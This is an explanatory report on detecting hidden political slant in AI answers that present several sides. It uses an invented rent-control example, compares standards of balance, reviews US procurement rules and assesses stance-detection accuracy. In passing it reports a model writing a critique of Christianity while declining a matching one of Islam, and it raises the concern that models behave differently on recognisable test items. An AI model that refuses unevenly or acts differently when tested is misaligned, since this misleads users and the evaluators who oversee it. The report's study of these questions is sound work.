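# Measuring hidden slant in AI answers that present several sides

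## What hidden slant is, with an example

Hidden slant is a lean towards one side of a dispute in a text that sets out several sides and endorses none of them. People have long looked for it in newspapers, and they now look for it in the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The question has become political. US President Donald Trump signed an executive order saying that chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a test for The Washington Post.

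Our example is an answer to the question "Should cities adopt rent control?" Rent control is a legal limit on what landlords may charge. The answer below is invented, but chatbot users will recognize the type.

1. Rent control is a contested policy.
2. Supporters say it may help some tenants stay in their homes.
3. They argue it could also slow displacement.
4. Economists have found that it reduces the supply of rental housing.
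5. It also discourages landlords from maintaining their buildings, and it gives benefits to tenants who do not need them.
6. Tenant groups claim that these harms can be limited by good design.
7. However, exemptions for new buildings have rarely prevented a fall in supply.
8. The right choice depends on local conditions.

Side A, the case for rent control, consists of sentences 2, 3 and 6. Side B, the case against it, consists of sentences 4, 5 and 7. Sentences 1 and 8 belong to neither side.

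The slant is easy to miss on a first reading because each side gets three sentences and the last line leaves the decision to the reader. But side B's sentences are longer and make more separate points. Side A comes first and side B comes last. Side A's final point gets an immediate reply, while side B's final point, about exemptions for new buildings, gets none. Side A's benefits are qualified with "may", "some" and "could", while side B's harms are mostly stated as fact. The answer uses "say", "argue" and "claim" for supporters but "have found" for economists. The word "harms" also appears in side A's own sentence about good design, so side A seems to concede the damage before it defends itself.

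Some of this uneven treatment may be justified. If the evidence on supply is much stronger than the evidence on displacement, hedging both equally would mislead the reader. So whether the treatment counts as slant depends on what one thinks balance requires, which is a separate, hard problem.

### Slant, stance and framing

Slant is a difference in treatment that favours one side, judged against a stated standard of balance. Without that standard, we could say that side B's sentences are longer, but not that the difference favours either side. Slant is hidden when the answer presents several sides and endorses none. "Hidden" describes what the reader sees and doesn't imply intent.

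Stance is the position a text takes for, against or neutral towards a named target. If the target is rent control, sentence 2 is for, sentence 4 is against, and the answer as a whole is neutral because it ends by saying that the choice depends on local conditions. An answer can therefore be neutral in stance but slanted in treatment, which is what this report is about. Stance also depends on the target chosen. If the target is "exemptions for new buildings" instead, sentence 2 has no stance.

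Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that one reading seems natural. In the standard definition, which comes from media research, Entman (1993, *Framing*) describes it as a matter of selection and salience, where salience means making information more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define the problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement or recommend a remedy. The rent-control answer defines the problem mostly as housing supply, which sentence 4 introduces and sentence 7 returns to. In sentence 6, which should be its best chance to make its case, side A argues only that good design can limit the damage. The answer mentions early on what staying put is worth to a family, but doesn't return to it.

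Framing doesn't require a false statement. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose the safe option when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22 percent did when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome. Entman argues that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey a dominant frame, because including scattered opposing facts is not the same as challenging the frame. Sentences 2 and 3 are quite close to scattered opposing facts.

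### Four things it is easy to confuse with hidden slant

Hidden slant differs from a stated opinion, a refusal, a factual error and a one-sided essay written on request. If the answer had ended "cities should avoid rent control", readers could have recognized that as an opinion and discounted it as they would a columnist's view. A refusal gives no account of the dispute, so it has nothing to slant. A factual error may help one side, but a fact-checker can find it by checking each sentence, whereas an answer can have a hidden slant even if every sentence passes a fact check. A user who asks for a speech against rent control has no reason to complain that it leaves out the tenants.

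OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes similar distinctions. It splits political bias into five kinds and scores them separately. Two of them, personal political expression and political refusals, correspond to the stated opinion and the refusal above, though OpenAI counts only refusals without a valid reason. Two others are dismissing the user's viewpoint and amplifying it. Hidden slant falls under the fifth, asymmetric coverage, which means stressing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate, unless the user asked for a single side. OpenAI also accepts that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct".

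*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses a finer division, inspired by OpenAI's, in which language models acting as judges attach up to four flags to an answer. One flag is for treating a single position as the only defensible one, and another is for moral or prescriptive judgements that go beyond the evidence. The rent-control answer would get neither. A third flag, for loaded contrasts or asymmetric hedging, fits it well. The fourth is for leaving out one side's facts while presenting the other's. Whether it applies is arguable, because the answer gives no evidence for side A, but saying what is missing takes some knowledge of housing research.

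The nearest existing term is "covert political bias", from Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They point out that a sentence saying a speech was well received but contained controversial claims makes the speech sound better or worse depending on which half comes last. Their term is wider than hidden slant, though, because it also covers differences between two answers when neither presents more than one side. In one of their main examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to write a matching one of Islam.

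### Why agree-or-disagree tests cannot detect it

For years the usual way to look for political bias in a language model was to give it a questionnaire. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on two scales, one from left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian.

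This format does not allow the eight-sentence answer to the proposition "cities should adopt rent control." Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, measured how much the format excludes by giving ten models the 62 propositions and the four options without the usual instruction to pick one. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 percent argued both sides and only 6 percent were refusals. Yet 10 of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts meant to force a choice, which suppressed the kind of text in which hidden slant occurs.

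A model's answer to a forced choice doesn't reliably predict what it writes at length. Röttger and colleagues tested two models further, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both of which are now old. On roughly one proposition in three, the models mostly agreed with the proposition in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with it in free text. The free-text prompts still demanded a clear stance, so the experiment didn't show how a model treats two sides when it doesn't have to choose.

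The basic objection applies whichever models one tests. Tam (2026) points out in *The Neutral Mask* that a model that has to agree or disagree with more regulation of corporations cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides. One model might pick "disagree" on rent control every time, yet write scrupulously even answers when it isn't forced to choose. Another might pick "agree", yet write the eight sentences above when it isn't forced to choose. The questionnaire would score the first as an opponent of rent control and the second as a supporter, even though only the second slants against rent control in its ordinary answers.

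*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test, a forced-choice questionnaire, because the study involves millions of responses, too many for long written answers, and because earlier work found that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. These are fair reasons to use the test to compare forced choices on a large scale, and it is useful to know what a model picks when it has to choose. The paper acknowledges that the format misses the richness of the positions models express in open-ended answers.

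The test is unreliable even as a measure of forced choices. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that scores moved significantly with the wording of the prompt and with further training of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, describe a widely reported finding of liberal bias that disappeared when Colin Fraser reversed the order of the questions about the average Democrat and the average Republican. The model then agreed with Republicans most of the time. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) also raises the concern that closed questions are recognisable as test items, so a model's responses to them may differ from its ordinary behaviour.

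Open-ended questions are necessary but not enough. The rent-control answer would pass a test that lets the model write freely and then checks only whether both sides appear.

### How a model comes to write such answers

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage, it continues a political sentence in whatever voice the opening suggests. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at this stage and after the later training that turns it into an assistant. The early version continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Given an opening about abortion access, it called access a right. The later version described Medicare for All as a proposed reform and abortion access as a complex and sensitive topic, followed by arguments for and against.

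The two versions differ mostly in training on examples and ratings. People, or another AI model acting in their place, compare candidate answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters can see at a glance that an answer has a heading for arguments on both sides. They are much less likely to notice that only one side's claims are hedged with "may", particularly if they would have framed the issue the way the other side does. So this training quite plausibly teaches the form of balance more thoroughly than the substance.

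The origin of a lean is less clear. *MillStone* (2025) summarises research that points to both stages of training: training on politically slanted text shifts a model's output, but models appear relatively unbiased after the first stage, and the lean to the left shows up after the later training. These results rest largely on questionnaires like the Political Compass, so they share the problems of that method.

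One of Tam's experiments comes close to showing how hidden slant can be produced. Tam found patterns of internal activity in the model that correlated with partisan language in tweets by members of Congress, then strengthened them while the model wrote about diversity programmes in the federal government. With a pattern tied to attacks on President Biden, the early version called the programmes "a joke". With one tied to progressive advocacy, it called them a moral imperative. The assistant version produced a calm description both times, and Tam counts both as non-partisan, but the wording differed. Under the first pattern, the programmes aimed at a workplace that respects the differences of all employees; under the second, they addressed "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups. Tam describes this as a subtle shift in framing. It is one example from one small model,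 but neither description takes a stance, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect interference.

### Why one answer rarely proves anything

Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer, perhaps with side B first. The wording of the question can also change the answer. Röttger and colleagues switched the randomness off and found that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view".

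Newer models have the problem too. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. Switching sides is a much cruder change than moving a hedge, so if loaded terms can sometimes cause it, they would probably affect the order of the arguments and the choice of verbs at least as easily.

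The apparent slant may also have an innocent explanation. Phan and colleagues observe that each slanting technique is defensible on its own and that the bias is detectable only in aggregate. One side has to come last, and "economists have found" may be accurate. The model may also always open with a proposal's supporters and close with its critics. If so, it would end with the tenants' side when asked whether cities should abolish rent control.

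## What counts as balance

If a model always ends its answers with a proposal's critics, opponents of rent control get the last word when the question is about adopting it, and supporters do when the question is about abolishing it. Whether this habit is a slant depends on where we put the zero point, the treatment that favours neither side. There are three serious candidates for the zero point, and they often lead to different judgements of the same text.

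### Three standards

Equal treatment means that each side in an answer gets the same amount of whatever we are measuring, such as words, unanswered points or hedges per claim. Newspapers have long worked roughly this way. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes Entman's 1989 definition, under which reporters present the legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides and give both "roughly equal attention". Anyone can check for equal treatment without knowing which side is right. This is useful to reporters who have no time to test every claim, and to AI companies that would rather not rule on every dispute their users bring up.

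Giving each side equal space is attractive because it doesn't require judging who is right, but for the same reason it gives a baseless claim as much room as a sound one. Someone also has to decide beforehand which sides are "legitimate". Equal space doesn't always give each side an equal chance to make its case, either. Boykoff and Boykoff note that a new idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one, so equal time helps whoever is repeating what the audience already believes.

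Proportional treatment gives each side a share of the space that matches its support. If sides A and B have weights a and b, side A should get a/(a + b). The weights can come from evidence, expert opinion or public opinion, which may favor different sides. The argument for this standard is that most readers can't examine the evidence themselves, and proportional shares give them a roughly accurate picture. Newsrooms use a looser version. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, describes "weight-of-evidence" reporting, in which journalists present both views but tell the audience where most experts stand. The BBC's former governing body and the US broadcaster NPR have both recommended a similar approach.

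Someone has to decide how much weight each side gets. People who already oppose rent control will tend to find the evidence against it stronger, and if they also rate the answers, they can mistake a slanted answer for an accurate one. Weighting each side by the number of experts who support it avoids some of this bias, but it gives too little weight to a minority that turns out to be right.

Consistent treatment means that if the sides swap places, their treatment swaps too and nothing else changes. Testing it takes two questions. Suppose a model gives a proposal's supporters 40 words and its critics 60. Asked about adopting rent control, it gives those in favor of rent control 40 words and those against it 60. Asked about abolishing rent control, it gives those in favor of rent control 60 words and those against it 40. Each side gets 100 words in total, so strict consistency means equal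 treatment on average across the two questions. Several benchmarks use this standard because it doesn't require defining an ideal answer.

In its strict form, though, consistency ignores evidence just as equal treatment does. A looser form lets evidence count if the same rule applies to both sides, so a claim supported by good studies is stated as fact regardless of which side it favours. This is much more plausible, but it requires judging when two bodies of evidence are comparable, so the problem of weights returns. Neither form helps someone who asks only about adopting rent control, because they see only one answer of the pair and the answer that would balance it goes to someone else.

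Our rent-control answer fails equal treatment. It might pass proportional treatment, if the research on supply is as one-sided as the answer implies. We can't yet say whether it passes consistent treatment, because we haven't seen the model's answer about abolishing rent control.

### Vaccines, abortion and the minimum wage

Koehler calls the link between vaccines and autism "now-discredited". If someone asks a model whether vaccines cause autism, equal treatment would still give the link half the answer. Under proportional treatment, the model would say that vaccines don't cause autism, and perhaps explain why some people believe they do. Strict consistency also fails here, because if the question were reworded, the model would have to treat believers in the link the same way it had treated the scientists. The looser form of consistency agrees with proportional treatment. It also usefully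 requires a model that is blunt about this claim to be as blunt about equally discredited claims that appeal to people with different politics.

Proportional treatment is hard to apply to the question of whether abortion should be legal. Evidence can help show how a ban affects women's health, but no study can settle how to weigh a fetus's claim to life against a woman's claim to decide. The sides could be weighted by public opinion instead, but then the right answer would differ between countries and change with the polls, and a moral argument doesn't get worse by being unpopular. Equal treatment and consistent treatment both work better here and mostly agree, but under either it is hard to decide how many sides to count. Many people want abortion to be legal up to some point in pregnancy, and an answer split evenly between "always" and "never" leaves them out.

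In a poll that Koehler reproduces, the University of Chicago's business school asked economists at leading US universities whether they agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably reduce low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job. Thirty-eight percent agreed, 36 percent disagreed and 27 percent were uncertain. The poll is more than a decade old, so it may not reflect what economists think now. On those figures, "yes" and "no" should get about the same treatment under all three standards. Proportional treatment also implies that about a quarter of the answer should go to "we don't know", which a two-sided layout leaves out. If new research moved the economists to 80 against 20, proportional treatment would require the answer to change to match, but equal treatment would not.

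### What false balance does

The vaccine case is an example of false balance, which means treating positions equally when the evidence for them is very unequal. In the best-known study of false balance, Boykoff and Boykoff looked at how four leading US newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They found 3,543 news articles and read a random sample of 636. They compared the coverage with the conclusion of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed scientific body, that human activity was contributing to warming.

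Of the 340 articles that dealt with the human contribution, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 percent presented both sides but stressed the human contribution, 6 percent presented only the human contribution, and the remaining 6 percent stressed doubts about it. In every year from 1990 onwards, the share of balanced articles differed significantly from what the scientific consensus would warrant.

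The direction of slant in the same 340 articles depends on what we count as balance. If balance means equal treatment, the newspapers leaned towards the scientists, since 41 percent of articles favoured the human contribution and only 6 percent favoured the doubters. They leaned towards the doubters if balance means proportional treatment, because more than half of the articles gave a small minority an equal hearing.

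Boykoff and Boykoff didn't test readers, so their figures can't show that anyone was misled. A critic in Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) pointed out that, in repeated surveys, the US public strongly accepted the scientific consensus.

In one experiment, Koehler tested the effect on 393 Americans recruited online. Each saw one of four statements that the Chicago panel had voted on. Two had strong support. 93 percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 86 percent agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers. The other two, on the minimum wage and on whether automation had held down wages, divided the panel. Everyone saw the exact percentages, and some participants also saw a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed.

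People who read the comments perceived less agreement on the two statements with strong support, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy, even though the percentages already showed how much agreement there was. The comments changed little on the divided statements. They also had no statistically clear effect when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree.

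Three earlier experiments, with about 800 people in all, used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or been lukewarm about each film, then estimated its overall score. When they were also shown an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, their estimates differed less between good and mediocre films. The effect was modest in the first two experiments, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and nearly 0.6 in the third, where participants had to read each excerpt in order to rate it.

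These are short online tasks on subjects that few people feel strongly about, and they measure what readers think experts believe, not what readers believe themselves. Climate change is a harder test, and Northwestern University (2022) reported research in which false balance led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on it. It also reported that a statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's results suggest that such statements don't cancel the effect completely. So an AI answer that opens with "nearly all experts agree" and then gives each side a paragraph may still leave readers thinking that the experts are divided.

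### Facts, values and questions that mix them

Boykoff and Boykoff also used a more debatable measure, coding 367 articles for how they covered what to do about warming. They found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists generally agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain (2008) accepted that the study had found real problems in how journalists described the science, but objected that the science and what ought to be done are separate questions.

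The objection seems right. Climate scientists have special authority on what carbon dioxide does to temperatures, but much less on how much today's workers should sacrifice for people not yet born. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who considers equal weight a fundamental check on bias in political and social matters but a problem in scientific ones. A reasonable default is therefore to treat views proportionally on questions of fact and equally on questions of value, and to apply the looser kind of consistency to both.

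Most policy questions combine questions of fact with questions of priority. Whether the minimum wage should go up depends partly on how many jobs would be lost and how much the remaining workers would gain, which are factual questions. It also depends on how to weigh the losses against the gains, and two people who accept the same estimates can disagree about that. The best answer clearly separates the two parts, reports the estimates in proportion to the evidence, and presents the competing priorities evenly.

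The rent-control answer doesn't do this. It sets findings about housing supply against the hopes of tenant groups, which makes side B look stronger on the whole question when it is strong on only one factual point. A better answer would report what research has found on supply and displacement, then explain that people disagree about how much current tenants' security should count against the needs of those still looking for a home.

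Facts and values can't always be cleanly separated. One of the few economists who rejected the statement about taxi fares commented "Efficiency is NOT the same as welfare!" and added that the policy was probably good, though some people would lose. This economist seems to have agreed with the others about supply and demand. The disagreement was about what "welfare" should cover, but the poll counted it as expert dissent on a question of fact. Choosing which facts to report also requires a judgment about what matters, even when an answer discusses only supply.

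### Whether neutrality is possible at all

This assumes that some treatment of the sides would be neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can completely avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others, but that developers can approximate neutrality and often should.

Fisher and colleagues start from the premise that taking a position is unavoidable. They argue that neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, that moderate views are as political as any others, and that silence helps whichever side is already stronger. The point about tolerance is correct, but an answer can still be neutral between people who accept tolerance, and Fisher and colleagues concede something close to this when they discuss alternative views. The point about moderate views counts against a model that settles every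 dispute in the middle, but an answer can set out several sides without adopting the middle one. The point about silence applies much more to a model that refuses to discuss rent control than to one that explains the cases for and against it.

They next argue that nobody could verify neutrality anyway, because an action's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. This overlooks the text of an answer, where a reader can count how many of each side's claims are hedged without knowing what the developer intended or how anyone later voted. Interpreting the count requires a standard of balance, but not knowledge of the developer's intentions.

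The technical premise is that training data and human raters introduce biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer by chance. Both points are true, but they show that full neutrality is difficult, not impossible, and Fisher and colleagues themselves describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge. A model that was neutral on average would have no systematic slant, which would be a great improvement.

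Fisher and colleagues also doubt that full neutrality is always desirable. They note that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, and that companies have free speech rights. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so neutrality could mean including misinformation. This last concern is the problem of false balance, which is a reason to reject equal treatment of factual claims but not to give up on neutrality.

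Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is impossible but worth approximating, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight approximations. In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer related information without answering directly, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. Across many answers, it can behave the same way regardless of who is asking or the topic's politics, or it can mirror each user's bias. Its developer can also publish the model's leanings. The eighth is a market of many models with different biases.

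This list of approximations is useful, but the options approximate different ideas of neutrality. For example, a model can't treat everyone alike and also mirror each user. We need to choose a standard before we can say which option is closer to neutral, and the argument that neutrality is a matter of degree doesn't provide one.

Two of the eight bear directly on hidden slant. One, which Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, is close to consistent treatment. They write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that model M responds to request x in about the same way under two sets of background information, K and L, such as whether the user is in a liberal or a conservative state. They extend the idea to topics, so a model should express similar sentiment when asked how it feels about Trump and about Obama. They accept that each answer may still be biased on its own.

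The other kind of balance is presenting all reasonable viewpoints, or "reasonable pluralism". An answer can meet this standard while giving some viewpoints more room or more hedges than others. When Fisher and colleagues put political opinion questions to GPT-4o, now an old model, 99.3 percent of its responses counted as pluralistic.

### The US government's definition

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI"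 (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Truth-seeking is close to proportional treatment of facts. Ideological neutrality is harder to match with any of the three standards because it has no rule about what each side should get. It mainly concerns manipulation and intent, so it might not cover a slant introduced by accident during training. The order also directs officials to let vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The only dogma the order names is one that its author's political opponents tend to favour, which is hard to reconcile with consistent treatment.

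The main guidance is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo to agencies from the White House budget director. Vought restates the definition of neutrality without the words "such as DEI". New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests. Vought gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which best fits the view of balance as consistent treatment. The memo sets no passing score and lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

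Both the order and the memo were still in force in late 2026. In an October 20 memo, the Pentagon gave purchasing staff template contract language and told them compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has adopted a softer contract clause of its own. The clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually and prioritize accuracy and objectivity.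 The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend its use of a model at any time.

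## How much space each side gets

The obvious thing for an automated bias test to count is the space each side gets. Counting is easy once we know which words belong to which side. We sorted the eight sentences about rent control by hand, but a test that covers thousands of answers needs software to do the sorting, and the software's mistakes affect the result.

### Assigning text to sides

The usual tool is stance detection, the automatic labelling of text by its stance. Researchers choose a target, which can be a thing ("rent control") or a claim ("cities should adopt rent control"), and a unit of text, such as a sentence or a whole answer. A program then takes the target and the text together and assigns a label from a fixed set, usually favour, against or neutral. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write this as y = f(t, u), where t is the target,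 u the text and y the label. Their neutral label also covers text that is ambiguous or unrelated to the target, so it doesn't imply that the text is balanced.

The choice of target and the choice of unit both affect the result. In one of Li and colleagues' two tests, all five of the models they prompted did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a thing, and disputes are usually about claims. The unit matters because one sentence can serve both sides. If the unit is a sentence, "Rent control helps current tenants but reduces supply" gets a single label, so either half of it counts toward the wrong side or all of it counts toward neither.

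Stance differs from sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text sounds. Sentence 5 of our answer contains the positive word "benefits" but argues against rent control, because the benefits go to tenants who don't need them. Sentence 6 contains "harms" but argues for rent control. A program that scored only the tone of the words could easily put both sentences on the wrong side. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) list this mismatch among seven things that make a text's stance hard to label, and give the example of irony, where someone uses praise to express opposition.

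The best-known early test of stance detection took place in 2016 at SemEval, a series of competitions for programs that analyse language. Programs had to label English tweets as for a social or political target, against it, or neither. The test set that Niu and Zhang use has 1,249 tweets on five targets. The official score averages a program's performance on "for" and "against" and leaves out "neither".

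A person who tweets about a policy often has a view on it, and the label records that view. Sentence 2 of our answer, however, reports what supporters say without endorsing it. Under the strict definition, which covers only the author's own attitude, a labeller could fairly call it neutral. To measure space, we need to label whose case the sentence presents. Accuracy on tweets and online comments is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy on two-sided answers.

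### How accurate the labels are

Li and colleagues tested models on the 3,006 test examples in VAST, a collection of English texts paired with targets. GPT-5.6 chose the right label 78.5 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.8 percent. Jev, a specialised model that only picks from fixed options, scored 78.1 percent at about a fiftieth of GPT-5.6's cost. Qwen2.5 7B, a small 2024 model, scored highest, at 79.3 percent, after the researchers trained it on VAST's separate training examples. They ran the general-purpose models with reasoning switched off, so those models might score higher with it on.

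All five prompted models were better at labelling "against" than "favour". The researchers scored each label with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. The gap in F1 was 4 points for GPT-5.6 and 8 for Qwen3.8-Flash. Unequal error rates are worse for measuring slant than equal ones, because they can make an even text look uneven.

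GPT-5.6 labelled 74.7 percent of 2,584 Chinese conversations correctly and made about 655 errors. Only 35 of those errors confused "favour" with "against", compared with 373 for Jev. GPT-5.6's other errors all involved the neutral label. So a good labeller seldom puts a sentence on the opposite side. It's much more likely to mark a sentence that takes a side as neutral, or to assign a side to a neutral sentence.

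Niu and Zhang, who tested older models, found a pattern in these errors. The models tended to mislabel easily interpreted tweets as "against" and tweets with an indirect stance as "none". GPT-4o-mini was right on 86 percent of one large group of easy tweets and on 38 percent of the hardest ones. The researchers tried 15 remedies on the hard tweets, including looking up background information and having several copies of a model debate the label. These remedies often reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

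A program can get a good headline score while labelling many texts neutral, as a Llama model did in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), where it scored well on "favour" and "against". The choice of score can also change which program ranks first. In the *StanceEval 2026* (2026) competition, the best baseline programs reached about 70 percent accuracy on one track and 69 percent on the other, but on both tracks a different program came first when the score left out texts with no stance.

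Whole answers that take a side are easier to label. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models questions such as which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute. They used one model to label the answers and another to check the labels. Of the 60 cases they examined by hand, 58 were right. With a sample that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 99 percent. The questions also pushed the models to choose a side, which makes labelling easier.

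### Why a "neutral" label isn't enough

Even a correct label for a whole text may not show the balance inside it. The largest recent example is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues from Chalmers University of Technology and its partners. They had six models write Swedish texts ahead of Sweden's September 2026 election, combining 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as an essay or a LinkedIn post. Each combination had a neutral wording, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. That makes 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in total.

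Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave each text one of six labels: only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or refusal. With the neutral wording, at least half of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. The same was true on 43 proposals for Gemini, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. The university's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), described GPT as "mostly delivering neutral and balanced texts".

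GPT may well have written balanced texts, but the labels can't distinguish them from texts with a moderate lean. The neutral label covers texts that are descriptive, explanatory, unclear or roughly balanced. The labels on either side of it are for texts that "overwhelmingly" favour one side, so a text that gives one side 60 percent of its words would probably be labelled neutral, as would our rent-control answer.

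Averaging the labels hides more information. Bruinsma and colleagues converted them to scores from +2 (only for) to −2 (only against) and averaged the scores for each model and proposal. They point out that an average near zero can mean either that most texts were neutral or that opposing texts cancelled out. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts for, 25 neutral and 37 against, not counting three refusals. The average of −0.46 looks like a mild lean, although half the texts argued mostly or only against.

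The study is more informative about the direction in which each model tends to argue, which it was designed to measure. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. It averaged +1.22 on whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but no difference between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

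Two details of the method limit even these findings. The researchers had not yet finished checking a sample of 540 labels against human judgement. They also capped the length of each text and kept texts that hit the cap. If a text began with the case for a proposal, the cap could have cut it off before the case against, making a two-sided text look one-sided.

### Counting space in the rent-control answer

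To see the balance inside an answer, we have to label its parts and add them up. The result can be a single number, the signed index

(B − A) / (B + A),

where A and B are the amounts of text on each side. It runs from −1, when side A gets everything, to +1, when side B does. Zero means equal amounts. The table applies it to our example.

| What we count | Side A | Side B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
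| Sentences | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Words | 30 | 42 | 0.17 |
| Words, leaving out phrases such as "supporters say" | 22 | 38 | 0.27 |
| Separate arguments | 3 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Separate arguments, if sentences 2 and 3 make the same point | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

For words, the index is 12/72, or 0.17, which is the difference between side A's share of 42 percent and side B's share of 58 percent. We left out the 13 neutral words in sentences 1 and 8. Dividing by all 85 words would give 0.14, and a longer neutral introduction would lower the figure further without changing how the answer treats the two sides.

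Sentence counts are the weakest measure here. Sentence 5 contains two of side B's arguments and, at 19 words, is almost three times as long as sentence 3, but each sentence counts once. Word counts reflect the difference in length, and two people who agree on which text belongs to each side will get the same total. But padding raises a side's word count. Eight of side A's 30 words identify who is speaking, compared with four of side B's 42. Without those words, side A's share falls to 37 percent.

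Counting arguments comes closer to what a reader might remember, but the count depends on what qualifies as a separate argument. Staying in one's home and avoiding displacement are arguably the same thing, which leaves side A with two arguments. Someone could also merge sentences 4 and 7 because both are about supply. Merging only those two gives each side three arguments and an index of zero. Reasonable people could therefore report an index anywhere from 0 to 0.33 for the same eight sentences. The rules for merging need to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it's too easy to pick rules that produce the expected slant.

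### How labelling errors hide slant

Suppose side B really has 60 percent of the sentences in a large set of answers, and a program labels 80 percent of each side's sentences correctly and assigns the rest to the other side. Side B then keeps 80 percent of its own sentences and gains 20 percent of side A's:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

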